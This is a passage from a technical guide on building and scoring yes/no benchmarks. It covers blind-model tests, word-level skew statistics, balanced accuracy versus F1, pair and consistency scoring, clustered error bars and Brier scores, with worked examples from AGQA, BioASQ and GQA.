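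The selection also affects the study's main result, that between 9% and 27% of replies changed category within five minutes at the most stable setting. Kirsten and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which a model was undecided, so ordinary yes/no questions would probably produce fewer changes. In a benchmark, the same selection would disadvantage the model used to choose the questions and any others that are uncertain about the same things.

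Dataset builders who need equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers should count the gold answers, not a model's predictions. A model's uncertainty can still help find hard questions, provided someone then confirms that each has one defensible answer.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on what a builder can change and still know the answer.

| What the builder has | Suitable method | Main precaution |
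|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of recorded values | All four variants | Exclude ties and keep or delete whole pairs |
| A program that can recompute answers | Changed slot values | Check the balance for each value |
| Far more items than needed | Downsampling within templates | Check which subjects disappear |
| Questions with many possible answers | Smoothing | Decide how much of the natural pattern to keep |
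| Fixed questions about images | A second image | Have new people answer, and count unpaired items |
| News or other running text | Requests for both answers | Verify the answers and compare the wording |

A builder can also combine methods, for example by changing slot values first and then downsampling only the templates that are still uneven. This loses fewer items than downsampling alone. When splitting the set into training and test portions, the builder should keep both halves of a pair in the same portion. Otherwise, a system could learn the fact behind a test question from the question's reversed form.

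Some sets should stay uneven, because balancing them can penalise a system whose forecasts match the base rate. Suppose 30% of the events in a forecasting set happen, and one system gives every event a probability of 30% while another gives every event 50%. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where "yes" counts as 1, "no" counts as 0 and lower scores are better. The first system scores 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, and the second scores 0.25. If the set is downsampled to an even split, the first system's score worsens to 0.29 while the second's stays at 0.25, which reverses their order.

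## Testing whether a balanced set can still be guessed

Suppose a set has 200 questions about home videos, all beginning "Were they holding a dish". Half end "before opening the refrigerator", and the answer to 80 of these is "yes". The other half end "before lying down", and the answer to 20 of these is "yes". Half of all the answers are therefore "yes", but a rule that answers "yes" when the question mentions a refrigerator and "no" otherwise gets 160 of the 200 right, or 80%, without using the videos.

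The skew appears only when someone groups the questions by their endings. Downsampling within each ending would fix it but remove 120 of the 200 questions.

### Dishes and refrigerators in AGQA

Yes/no answers in AGQA, the set of generated questions about home videos, could still be guessed after balancing. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues sorted the yes/no questions into categories and deleted some until half the answers in each category were "yes". One category held all the questions about holding a dish, whatever their endings, such as "before opening a refrigerator". Someone about to open a refrigerator is probably in a kitchen, where people are more likely to hold a dish, so that ending was still a clue that the answer was "yes".

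AGQA's "exists" questions, which ask whether something happened, contained strong clues to their answers. Exactly half the answers were "yes", but a blind version of HCRN, a neural network for video questions, scored 72.12% after training on AGQA questions without the videos. The version with videos scored 72.22%. Human checkers accepted 79.80% of the recorded answers in this group.

For AGQA 2.0, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the time phrase to the category, so that questions about holding a dish before opening the refrigerator were balanced separately. This did not help with questions that have no time phrase, such as whether someone was running before or after watching television. The clues in those questions probably came from indirect descriptions of objects, so the team made categories from the program behind each question. Blind HCRN then scored 50.10% on the "exists" questions.

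The balanced set shrank by 42%, from 3.9 million questions to 2.27 million. Stricter balancing explains only part of this, because the repairs to wording and templates had already cut the unbalanced pool from 192 million to 96.85 million. The balanced set is about 2% of the pool in both versions. With a smaller pool, balancing within such fine categories would leave too few questions.

The new set also changed the results for models that had the videos. The table shows accuracy on all questions with two possible answers.

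| Model | AGQA, with video | AGQA 2.0, with video | AGQA 2.0, blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSAC | 54.19% | 48.87% | 49.01% |
| HME | 59.77% | 48.91% | 48.68% |
| HCRN | 58.11% | 47.97% | 49.12% |

On these questions, the models had apparently learned to use the wording and almost nothing from the videos. Scores on them can fall slightly below 50% because some name two options, and a model can answer with something else. The videos helped more on open questions, where they raised HCRN's score from 31.24% to 36.34%.

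Later results make it unlikely that scores are near chance because the new questions are unanswerable or have random answer keys. *MIST* (2022) describes a model that picks out the frames and image regions most relevant to a question. The model scored 58.28% on AGQA 2.0's two-answer questions, including 60.33% on "exists" questions and 67.24% on questions about the order of events. A simpler variant that averages all the frames scored 49.26% on the same two-answer questions, so most of the difference probably comes from what MIST extracts from the video.

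### Training a model to guess

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the usual test in four steps.

1. Choose which part of the input to keep, such as the question text.
2. Delete everything else from both the training and the test items.
3. Train a new model on the reduced training items.
4. Score it on the reduced test items.

The result should be close to the constant-answer baseline. Calculating it for each question template as well as for the whole set can reveal templates whose strong clues barely change the overall average.

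Instead of training a model, many dataset builders give the questions to an existing language model without the video. *STRAND* (2026), a set of yes/no questions about videos, pairs each true statement with one in which a single fact is false. The answer is "yes" for 50.8% of its 977 main questions, and Llama-3.1-70B scored 52.6% from the text alone. The standard error is about 1.6 points, so this score is consistent with guessing.

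A blind test can find problems even when the model hasn't been trained on the benchmark's questions. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) reports that every model it tested scored more than 20 points above chance on video benchmarks without the videos, and that the best, Gemini-3.1-Pro, scored 42.7 points above. But an untrained model has had no chance to learn the patterns in the generator's questions and answers. Llama may have no reason to associate a particular phrase with "yes", while a model trained on a few thousand similar questions could learn that the phrase nearly always goes with "yes". *STRAND*'s result therefore doesn't show how well a trained model could guess.

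Paleka and colleagues trained a blind model to look for such habits in forecasting questions. They used DeBERTa, a small language model released in 2021, too early to have learned about the events in the questions. They gave it no news articles and balanced the yes/no questions so that always giving the same answer would score 50%. They also trained it on earlier questions and tested it on later ones, because with a random split, a training question about who won an election could reveal the answer to a test question about who won the primaries.

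The accuracies must be adjusted before they can be compared, because the score expected from chance depends on the number of options. If p is that chance score, the earlier formula, s + (1 − s)p, still gives the accuracy of a system that reliably answers a share s of the items. The last column of the table gives the s that would produce each accuracy.

| Questions | Chance | DeBERTa | s |
|---|---|---|---|
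| Daily Oracle, four options | 25% | up to 80% | 73% |
| New questions from a similar generator, four options | 25% | 55% | 40% |
| Manifold, yes/no | 50% | 59% | 18% |
| Metaculus, yes/no | 50% | 55% | 10% |

Paleka and colleagues made the second set by reproducing the Daily Oracle generator with a newer model and better prompts. These changes removed some of the clues, but far from all. Manifold, like Metaculus, is a platform where people write the questions.

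Excessive detail in a question is one likely clue to its answer. Daily Oracle has one question about a body in a Detroit trash can and another about whether an apple juice recall will grow to exactly 133,500 cases. A model can learn that such details go with "yes". Asking for one "yes" and one "no" question per article evens out the labels but does not remove the details.

### Training on the test set

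Many benchmarks for models that handle images or videos consist only of test questions, so they provide no data for training a blind model. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose training it on the test questions themselves. Their Test-set Stress-Test is meant for builders to run before releasing a benchmark, not for training models that will be put to use.

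A program divides the test questions into five parts, called folds. It trains a blind model on the questions, answer options and gold answers in four of the folds, then scores it on the fifth. It does this five times, with a fresh copy of the model and a different fold left out each time, so every question gets a score from a model that has not trained on it. A question with a high score is a candidate for rewriting or removal. Brown and colleagues used this kind of evidence to make a pruned version of VSI-Bench.

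The blind model in their main experiments is Qwen2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. They also score it before any training to measure what it could already answer. The increase in its score after training measures what it can learn from the other test questions.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (videos of indoor spaces) | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
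| CV-Bench (objects in images) | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar (images, chosen to require vision) | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME (videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU (images, many academic subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The large gains are on the two benchmarks that programs generated from templates, and some of the clues are easy to find. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer 2. When CV-Bench asks which of two objects is closer to the camera, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 that include one.

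The test can reveal clues that an untrained blind model misses. Without training, Qwen2-7B scored 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and 24.2 on MMStar, both close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Training raised its score by 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions but only 5.4 on MMStar.

Training on MMMU's questions, by contrast, helped very little, but GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the images. It probably relied on general knowledge of the subjects rather than on patterns in the test. Balancing the answers would not prevent this, because the text of many questions contains enough information to answer them.

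Small differences between gains mean little, because the gains depend on the scoring method and vary between training runs and folds. In the table, multiple-choice scores are based on the probability the model gives to the gold option, and numerical scores on how close the answer is to the right value. Counting each multiple-choice answer as right or wrong instead changes the gain on MMMU from −0.7 to 5.4 points. The gain on CV-Bench ranged from about 13 to 18 points when Brown and colleagues repeated the training or changed the folds.

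They also tried a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, which trains in seconds and shows which clues it relies on. For questions about an object's size, it relied almost entirely on the average size of that type of object in the training folds. Some types, such as dishwashers, barely vary in size. A dataset builder could drop questions about these types or look for more unusual objects.

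The averages must come only from the training folds. If a program also uses the gold answer of the question it is scoring, it will find a clue that no test-taker could use. One check is to shuffle the gold answers in the held-out fold, which should leave that fold's clues unchanged.

### Keeping related questions together

Brown and colleagues first assigned questions to folds at random, so questions about one video could end up in different folds. For example, a training question might give the order in which a bed, a guitar, a lamp and a fan first appear in a video. A held-out question that mentions the guitar and the fan is probably about the same video, so the model can reuse the order it learned, which it couldn't do with a video that was not in its training data.

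Assigning whole scenes to folds prevents this. It lowered the random forest's score on VSI-Bench from 43.0 to 38.8, with most of the drop in questions about the order of appearance. Qwen2-7B's gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so most of what it had learned applied to new scenes. Brown and colleagues recommend reporting both results, since the difference shows how much of the score comes from training on other questions about the same scene.

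For other data, a group might be all the questions from one news article or about one lake. Mirrored pairs should stay together here too. If they are split, a model that matches words will wrongly give the held-out question the same answer as its reversed form. This can push its score below 50% and hide real clues elsewhere in the set.

### When the blind model fails

A high blind score proves that a set contains clues, but a low one doesn't rule them out, because the model may be too weak to find them or have too few questions to learn from. The 50.10% on AGQA 2.0 came from one fairly old network, and a stronger one might score higher.

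The test can also miss a clue that depends on the part of the input it removes. Feng and colleagues demonstrate this with SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They made three copies of each pair, one for each label, and replaced the first sentence in each copy with its label. A model given only the second sentence cannot beat chance, because the same sentence appears once with each label, but a model given both sentences can answer correctly by copying the first.

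Testing each sentence separately would expose that trick, so a subtler version puts one code word in each sentence, and only the combination gives the label. For example, A with B means "implies", A with F means "contradicts", and C with B also means "contradicts". A model that sees only one of the sentences scores at chance, but a model that sees both can get every item right without understanding any English.

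The original data contained a milder case. A model given only the second sentence scored 70.10%. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, equivalent to solving 15% of the items it had missed. In one of these items, the added noun is "camera" and the second sentence says that a boy is crying. A camera does not contradict crying, but people in the training sentences often smile at cameras.

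A set of questions about images could have a similar fault. If every picture added to produce a "no" came from a different collection than the original pictures, a system could recognise the added ones by their colours or resolution and answer "no". Testing the system on the questions alone would not reveal this, because each question appears once with each answer and the system would score 50%.

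### Checking single words

A simpler check needs no model at all. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in a test of language understanding, no single word should predict the answer. For yes/no questions, this means that the questions containing any given word should be half "yes". If a word occurs in n questions and a share p̂ of them have the answer "yes", the test statistic is

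z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25/n).

In the set about dishes, "refrigerator" occurs in 100 questions, of which 80% have the answer "yes", so z = 0.3/0.05 = 6. With thousands of words to test, some will have high z values by chance, so the threshold has to be strict. It is about 5 for 28,000 words, the number in the SNLI analysis. "Refrigerator" exceeds this threshold, but "holding" does not, because it occurs in all 200 questions and half of them have the answer "yes".

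A larger dataset makes smaller skews detectable. To reach a threshold of 5, a word that occurs 100 times must have 75% "yes" answers, while one that occurs 10,000 times needs only 52.5%. Filtering can easily produce skews this small. If the questions containing a word start evenly split, and a filter rejects a share r of the "no" questions but keeps all the "yes" questions, the share of "yes" becomes 1/(2 − r). Rejecting a tenth gives 52.6%. More data from the same process will not remove this skew, though a skew that small helps a guesser little unless it combines with others.

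Gardner and colleagues also examined what happens when people edit existing questions to even out the clues. If the questions containing a word are 80% "yes" and every edit keeps the word but reverses the answer, the edited questions are 20% "yes", which is just as skewed. If only half the edits reverse the answer, the edited questions are 50% "yes" (0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20%). They therefore recommend reversing about half the answers.

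Two sets of edits fit this prediction. In edited questions from BoolQ, the set of Google searches with yes/no answers, edits involving a typical word came with a reversed answer 43% of the time, and nearly all the detectable skews disappeared. Edits to a set of film reviews always reversed the label, and the skews did not noticeably shrink. The mathematics assumes that editors change words independently, which real editors do not do, so "half" is a guideline. Keeping the originals alongside edited versions that all have the opposite label would also balance any word the edits leave alone, but not the words that editors add, such as "not".

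### Clues made of several words

Even when every word is balanced across the labels, combinations of words can still predict the answer. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) illustrate this with four short reviews in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*.

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model could learn what the words mean, but it could also memorise the four pairs. If it memorised that "very good" is positive, it would get "not very good" wrong.

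Balancing pairs of words as well as single words can remove what a model should learn. Their second example is the XOR function, which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Neither input predicts the result by itself, but the pair determines it. To balance the pairs, a builder would have to add each one again with the opposite result, so the pairs would no longer predict the result. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text leaves nothing to learn.

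This argument applies to everything a system receives, so it matters less when the question comes with a video or a table. A builder can pair the same question with two videos that give opposite answers. This balances every combination of words in the question, so the answer depends on the video. A question with no context can't be balanced this way. "Is Lake Ambra larger than Lake Birk?" has only one true answer, and a system that gives it may have learned the fact rather than a pattern in the wording.

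Some clues also follow from the task itself. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) generated logic problems, each with a list of facts, a list of rules such as "if smart, evil", and a statement to prove. The answer is "true" if the facts and rules prove the statement. Adding a rule can make a new proof possible but can never undo an existing one, so any ordinary generator will tend to produce a higher share of "true" answers among problems with more rules. In one of their sets, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80.

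They trained BERT, a small language model, on these problems. It scored 95.5% on the hardest ones from the same generator but 57.3% on equally deep problems from a second generator that used the same rules of logic. They also showed how to set BERT's weights by hand so that it solves every problem of this kind, which means the lower score was not due to a lack of capacity.

Next, they balanced the yes and no answers for each number of rules up to 80, without changing the set's size or its mix of rule counts. Removing this clue raised BERT's score on the hardest problems from the second generator to 68.1%, but it required generating ten times as many problems as they kept. Going up to 110 rules would have required more than 100 times as many.

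The number of problems needed rises quickly when a builder tries to remove several clues together. If a share p of the problems in a group are "true", a builder needs 1/(2(1 − p)) times as many problems to get an even split and keep the group at its original size. The table applies this formula to one group as Zhang and colleagues define it more and more narrowly.

| Problems in the group | "True" answers | Times as many problems needed |
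|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 |
| Also a particular average rule length | 97.5% | 20.0 |
| Also 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 |

These figures are minimums, because other groups may be even more uneven. It would also be impossible to list every clue to remove, because any two clues together may form another.

### Clues that are also knowledge

Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that removing every such pattern would be desirable, even if it were possible. People leave much unsaid, and listeners fill the gaps with what is usually true, such as that elephants are taller than zebras or that someone who receives a gift is happy. These expectations are sometimes wrong, as when a gift is unwanted, but a system without them would understand less. Training a system on data in which half of all gifts disappoint would give it a false idea of how people usually react to gifts.

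The link between dishes and refrigerators is an expectation of this kind. Books are the closer object in 60 of 64 questions, but this pattern is harder to defend as knowledge because it probably depends on which photographs and object pairs the builders chose. Many clues are somewhere in between, and a blind score does not distinguish them.

Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing is still useful. It can remove some misleading patterns and so help models deal with new data, as BERT's improvement from 57.3% to 68.1% illustrates. They object to trying to remove all of these patterns. Their objection applies mainly to training data, because balancing a test set doesn't remove any knowledge from a model and only prevents the model from using that knowledge to score higher.

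How far to balance a test therefore depends on what its score is supposed to measure. Gardner and colleagues make this distinction for film reviews. The word "amazing" is a useful sign of a positive review if the goal is only to sort reviews, but a test of whether a system understands the surrounding sentence has to balance it out. Similarly, AGQA is meant to test whether a model can follow events in a video, so a correct guess about kitchens should not count, even if it is sensible.

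## Scoring models when yes and no are uneven

A dataset builder can also leave the labels uneven and correct for the skew in the scoring. Suppose a dataset has 800 questions whose answer is yes and 200 whose answer is no, and a system gives these answers.

| | System answers "yes" | System answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Gold answer "yes" | 720 | 80 |
| Gold answer "no" | 100 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, (720 + 100)/1,000 = 82%. Accuracy on yes-items is 720/800 = 90%, and accuracy on no-items is 100/200 = 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of these two rates, 70%.

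F1, another common score, combines precision and recall. Here precision is the share of the system's "yes" answers that are right, 720/820 = 87.8%, and recall is the same as accuracy on yes-items. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 720 / (2 × 720 + 100 + 80) = 88.9%.

This formula leaves out the 100 correct "no" answers. A system that answered "yes" to all 1,000 questions would get 800 right and 200 wrong, and its F1 would also be 88.9% (1,600/1,800). In this case, F1 therefore gives the same score to a system that recognises half the no-items and one that recognises none.

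### Always answering "yes"

Let p again be the share of yes-items. A system that always answers "yes" has an accuracy of p but a balanced accuracy of 50%, whatever p is. Its precision is p and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). The table compares an even set with one that is 92.8% "yes", like the questions that Jin and colleagues generated from medical titles.

| Score for always answering "yes" | 50% "yes" | 92.8% "yes" |
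|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 92.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| F1 for "yes" | 66.7% | 96.3% |
| F1 for "no" | 0% | 0% |
| Macro F1 | 33.3% | 48.1% |

F1 for "no" counts correct "no" answers but not correct "yes" answers, so it can differ from F1 for "yes" on the same set of answers. Macro F1 is the average of the two scores. It stays the same when the labels are swapped, but it still depends on the share of yes-items.

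Balanced accuracy also removes the effect of a system's guessing habit. Suppose a system knows the answers to a share s of both the yes-items and the no-items, and answers "yes" to the rest with probability g. Its accuracy is s + (1 − s)g on yes-items and s + (1 − s)(1 − g) on no-items. These add up to 1 + s, so g cancels out and

s = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1.

Statisticians call this quantity Youden's J. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for choosing a judge, a model that labels other models' responses, for example as safe or unsafe. If two models differ in their true rates of unsafe responses, the difference a judge measures is on average J times the true difference.

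In one example from Collot and colleagues, 83 of 1,000 responses are violations. Judge A catches 63 of them with 133 false alarms, and Judge B catches 47 with 69 false alarms. Judge B has the higher accuracy, 90% against 85%, but Judge A has the higher J, 0.61 against 0.49. Collot and colleagues conclude that choosing by accuracy gives the wrong judge. However, the two judges would be almost equally good at detecting a small difference between models. Judge A flags more responses, so its counts vary more from sample to sample, and dividing each J by the standard deviation of the judge's labels gives about 1.55 for Judge A and 1.53 for Judge B.

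### Why BioASQ changed its measure

BioASQ, a yearly competition in biomedical question answering, first scored yes/no questions by accuracy (*An overview of the BIOASQ large-scale biomedical semantic indexing and question answering*). It replaced accuracy with macro F1 as the official measure in its sixth edition, in 2018, and still used macro F1 in the twelfth, according to *Overview of BioASQ 2024* (2025).

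In *Results of the sixth edition of the BioASQ Challenge*, the organisers Nentidis, Krithara and colleagues (2018) write that macro F1 helps to identify systems that perform well "regardless of any dataset imbalance in the yes-no classes". They do not say outright that this was why they changed the measure, but it very probably was.

In that year's BioASQ *Task 6b* results, 15 of the 17 systems with yes/no scores in the first of five batches had exactly the same accuracy, 68.75%. Their F1 for "yes" was 81.48%, which is 2p/(1 + p) for p = 0.6875. A system gets this F1 if it always answers "yes" and a proportion p of the correct answers are "yes". The figures imply that all 15 systems answered "yes" every time, and that the batch had 32 yes/no questions, 22 with the answer "yes".

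A system based on an earlier entry called OAQA ranked below all 15 on accuracy, with 59.4%. It correctly answered 11 of the 22 yes-items and 8 of the 10 no-items, so its balanced accuracy was 65%. Its macro F1 of 59.0% was the highest in the batch. With only ten no-items, the standard error of that balanced accuracy is about 8 points, so a single batch is weak evidence that the system was better than guessing.

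Macro F1 corrects the ranking within a batch, but its scores are still not comparable between batches. Always answering "yes" gave a macro F1 of 38.6% in the fourth batch, where 63.0% of the answers were "yes", and 43.5% in the second, where 76.9% were. The balanced accuracy of this strategy would have been 50% in both. The choice of measure matters less for strong systems, since answering every question correctly scores 100% on all of them. By 2024, several systems were answering every yes/no question in a batch correctly.

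### How often a model answers "yes"

Two models can have similar balanced accuracies but favour opposite answers. In *Describe, Don't Decide*, Wu and Latecki (2026) gave eight vision-language models 670 questions from Hudson and Manning's GQA dataset about whether two things in a photograph have the same colour or material. The correct answer was "different" for three quarters of the questions. The table shows two of the models. InternVL3.5's overall accuracy is calculated from its other scores.

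| Model | Accuracy | When the two differ | When they are the same | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 79.1% | 97.0% | 25.6% | 61.3% |
| InternVL3.5 | about 58% | 51.8% | 76.2% | 64.0% |

Qwen3.5 had the highest accuracy of the eight models, but it leans toward answering "different", and always giving that answer would have scored about 75%. InternVL3.5 leans toward answering that pairs match, so its accuracy on this set is about 6 points below its balanced accuracy. On a set where most pairs match, its accuracy would be above its balanced accuracy.

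Poor visual perception is not the main cause of these tendencies. When Wu and Latecki cropped and enlarged the two objects for 600 of the questions, the models' average accuracy rose only from 68.2% to 69.3%. It rose to 83.8% when they instead asked the models about each object separately and compared the two replies with a fixed rule.

In *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) measure a model's bias toward "yes" by subtracting the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes" from the share the model answers "yes". On three benchmarks where about half the correct answers were "yes", LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" more than 90% of the time. At least about 40% of its answers must therefore have been wrong, so its accuracy could not have been much above 60%.

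Subtracting the share of yes-items from the share of "yes" answers works best on even sets. If 80% of the items are "yes" and a system gets 80% of the yes-items and 80% of the no-items right, it answers "yes" to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the questions. It seems to lean 12 points towards "no", although it is equally accurate on both kinds. For an uneven set, it is therefore safer to report accuracy separately for yes-items and no-items, along with the share of "yes" answers.

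Whether a model leans towards "yes" or "no" is hard to predict. *RBCorr* (2026) reports a moderate lean towards "no" in every model it tested on yes/no datasets. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also found a lean towards "no", regardless of whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) ran 1.35 million trials with ten models and found that the bias was widespread but took a different form in each. Scoring by accuracy on a skewed set will therefore favour some models for reasons unrelated to what they know.

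### Weighting or deleting

Balanced accuracy on the set of 1,000 questions is the same as accuracy with each no-item counted four times as heavily as each yes-item. It uses every item, while downsampling throws 600 away. If a system has accuracy a₁ on n₁ yes-items and a₀ on n₀ no-items, the standard error of its balanced accuracy is

½ √(a₁(1 − a₁)/n₁ + a₀(1 − a₀)/n₀).

If a test set has 800 questions with one answer and 200 with the other, and a system gets half of each kind right, the standard error of its balanced accuracy is ½ √(0.25/800 + 0.25/200), or about 2.0 points. Downsampling to 200 of each raises it to 2.5 points. Collot and colleagues object to deleting examples because it "wastes expensive gold labels".

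The gain is limited because the 200 no-items account for 80% of the variance. The standard error would stay above 1.7 points no matter how many yes-items were added, but adding 200 no-items would lower it to 1.5.

Deletion is still better when running the models costs more than writing the questions. With a budget of 400 answers per model, the standard error is 2.5 points for 200 items of each kind and 3.1 points for 320 yes-items and 80 no-items. Deletion also protects a public benchmark from users who report plain accuracy regardless of what its documentation recommends.

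Weighting can also give a few items too much influence when a builder balances many small groups. In a group of 99 yes-items and one no-item, the no-item counts as much as the other 99 together. If its gold answer is wrong, a system that answers every item correctly scores only 50% on the group. Downsampling leaves one item of each kind, so the mislabeled item counts no more than any other in the dataset.

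Neither method removes clues in the wording if it uses only the overall numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. In the invented set about holding a dish, the rule based on the word "refrigerator" has a balanced accuracy of 80% too.

### Credit only for both answers

If a dataset consists of mirrored pairs, each with one question whose answer is "yes" and one whose answer is "no", a scorer can give credit only when both answers in a pair are right. A system that always answers "yes" then scores 0, and one that flips a fair coin for each question scores 25%. More generally, a system that answers "yes" with probability g regardless of the question gets both right with probability g(1 − g), which is 9% for g = 0.9.

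The same rule works for any two questions with opposite answers. *MME* (2023) has two questions for each image, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no", and reports both ordinary accuracy and the score under this rule, which it calls "accuracy+". *HallusionBench* (2023) also has a score that requires a correct answer to every question about a figure.

Pair scores distinguish between systems that have the same ordinary accuracy. Suppose three systems each answer 60% of the pairs about lakes correctly and guess on the rest.

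| How the system guesses | Single questions right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| It gives the same answer to both questions | 80% | 60% |
| It flips a coin for each question | 80% | 70% |
| It picks a lake as the larger and answers both to match | 80% | 80% |

All three have equal knowledge. Pair scoring penalises contradictions but not consistent guesses. Contradictions are common in practice. Wu and Latecki asked each question once with "same" and once with "different", and on average the models' two answers contradicted each other for 31.4% of the questions, so at most 68.6% of the pairs could have had two right answers.

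Pair scoring also magnifies the effect of errors in the answer key. If 5% of the gold answers are wrong and no pair contains two of them, a perfect system scores 95% on single questions but only 90% on pairs.

Hudson and Manning extended the idea to related questions that aren't opposites. A program generated the questions in GQA, so it can also compute which answers follow from others. If the answer to "Is there a red apple to the left of the white plate?" is "yes", then there is a red fruit to the left of the plate, and the plate is to the right of the apple. For each question a system gets right, Hudson and Manning compute the system's accuracy on the questions whose answers follow from that one. The consistency score is the average of these accuracies.

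| | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| People | 89.3% | 98.4% |
| MAC, the best model tested | 54.1% | 81.6% |
| Blind model | 41.1% | 68.7% |
| Most common answer for each broad group | 28.9% | 51.8% |

MAC got almost one in five of the follow-up questions wrong even after answering the original question correctly. Consistency needs a baseline as much as accuracy does, since the method in the bottom row scores above 50% while using neither the image nor most of the question. The score also covers only follow-ups to questions that a system got right, so it cannot detect a system that is consistently wrong and is most useful alongside accuracy.

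### Error bars for related questions

The usual standard error assumes that each question is a separate draw, but the two halves of a mirrored pair test one fact, and GQA's 22 million questions come from only 113,000 photographs. If a photograph is dark, a system may get all the questions about it wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends treating such a group as a cluster. If s is the score on a question, s̄ is the average score and n is the number of questions, the clustered standard error is

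√(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)),

where SE is the usual standard error and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions i and j from the same cluster. If a system tends to get related questions right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows.

Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What forms a cluster | Usual error | Clustered error | Ratio |
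|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions about one passage | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | Translations of one question | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | Questions about one passage | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

The standard error falls with the square root of the number of questions, so DROP's 9,622 questions provide about as much information as 1,030 unrelated ones. RACE-H loses much less information, partly because it has only three or four questions per passage.

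Clustering can also reduce the standard error when pairs are mirrored. A system that always answers "yes" gets exactly one question right in every pair, so its accuracy is 50% on any sample of pairs and its true standard error is zero. For the three systems that guess 40% of the answers, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.9 percentage points on 1,000 pairs. The clustered error is 0.8 points for the one that repeats its answer within a pair, 1.0 for the coin-flipper and 1.3 for the consistent guesser.

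If a set has several pairs per image, the image should be the cluster, because it contains the pairs. For scores whose standard error has no simple formula, such as F1 or consistency, a program can draw whole images at random with replacement, recompute the score, and repeat a few thousand times. The spread of the results estimates the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the same with paraphrases, resampling each question together with all its rewordings.

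*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that standard error bars, including clustered ones, are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points. BioASQ's batch of 32 yes/no questions is well below that. For datasets this small, the paper recommends a Bayesian model of the clusters instead.

Comparing two models on the same questions takes less data than measuring each separately, because the same questions tend to be hard for both. Miller recommends computing the difference in score on each question and then the standard error of the mean difference. If each model's score has a standard error of 2 points and the scores are correlated at 0.5, the difference has a standard error of 2.0 points, compared with 2.8 if the scores were uncorrelated. When the questions are related, the standard error of the difference also needs to be clustered.

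### Probability forecasts

The Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, also depends on the share of "yes" answers. Suppose events of some kind happen with base rate b, and a forecaster gives each of them probability b. The squared error is (1 − b)² when the event happens and b² when it does not, so the expected score is

b(1 − b)² + (1 − b)b² = b(1 − b).

A forecaster who always predicts the base rate gets an average Brier score of 0.25 when that rate is 50%, 0.13 when it is 15% and 0.05 when it is 5%. Lower scores are better, so this forecaster seems to improve as the events become rarer. An average Brier score of 0.15 would be good on a set with a base rate of 50%, but on a set with a base rate of 15% it would be worse than the score from always predicting 15%.

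Average scores can also mislead when a single set mixes questions with different base rates. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 with a base rate of 5%. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but gives the base rate for the other questions, and scores (0.25 + 0)/2 = 0.125. Another gives the base rate for the rare events but lowers the score on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15, for an average of about 0.10. The second forecaster gets the better score, although predicting rare events perfectly is arguably the greater achievement.

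One remedy is to divide each group's score by b(1 − b), where b is the group's base rate, and subtract the result from 1. Always forecasting the base rate then scores 0, and perfect forecasts score 1. The forecaster who is perfect on rare events now averages 50% over the two groups, and the other forecaster averages 20%. However, the adjusted score is unstable for rare events. With 50 questions and a base rate of 5%, it depends mostly on two or three outcomes.

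Scores such as balanced accuracy give equal total weight to the events that happened and those that did not. This penalises forecasts that match the base rate, just as downsampling does, so it does not solve the problem of uneven labels. Plain accuracy is no better, because it treats forecasts of 1% and 49% as the same answer, "no".

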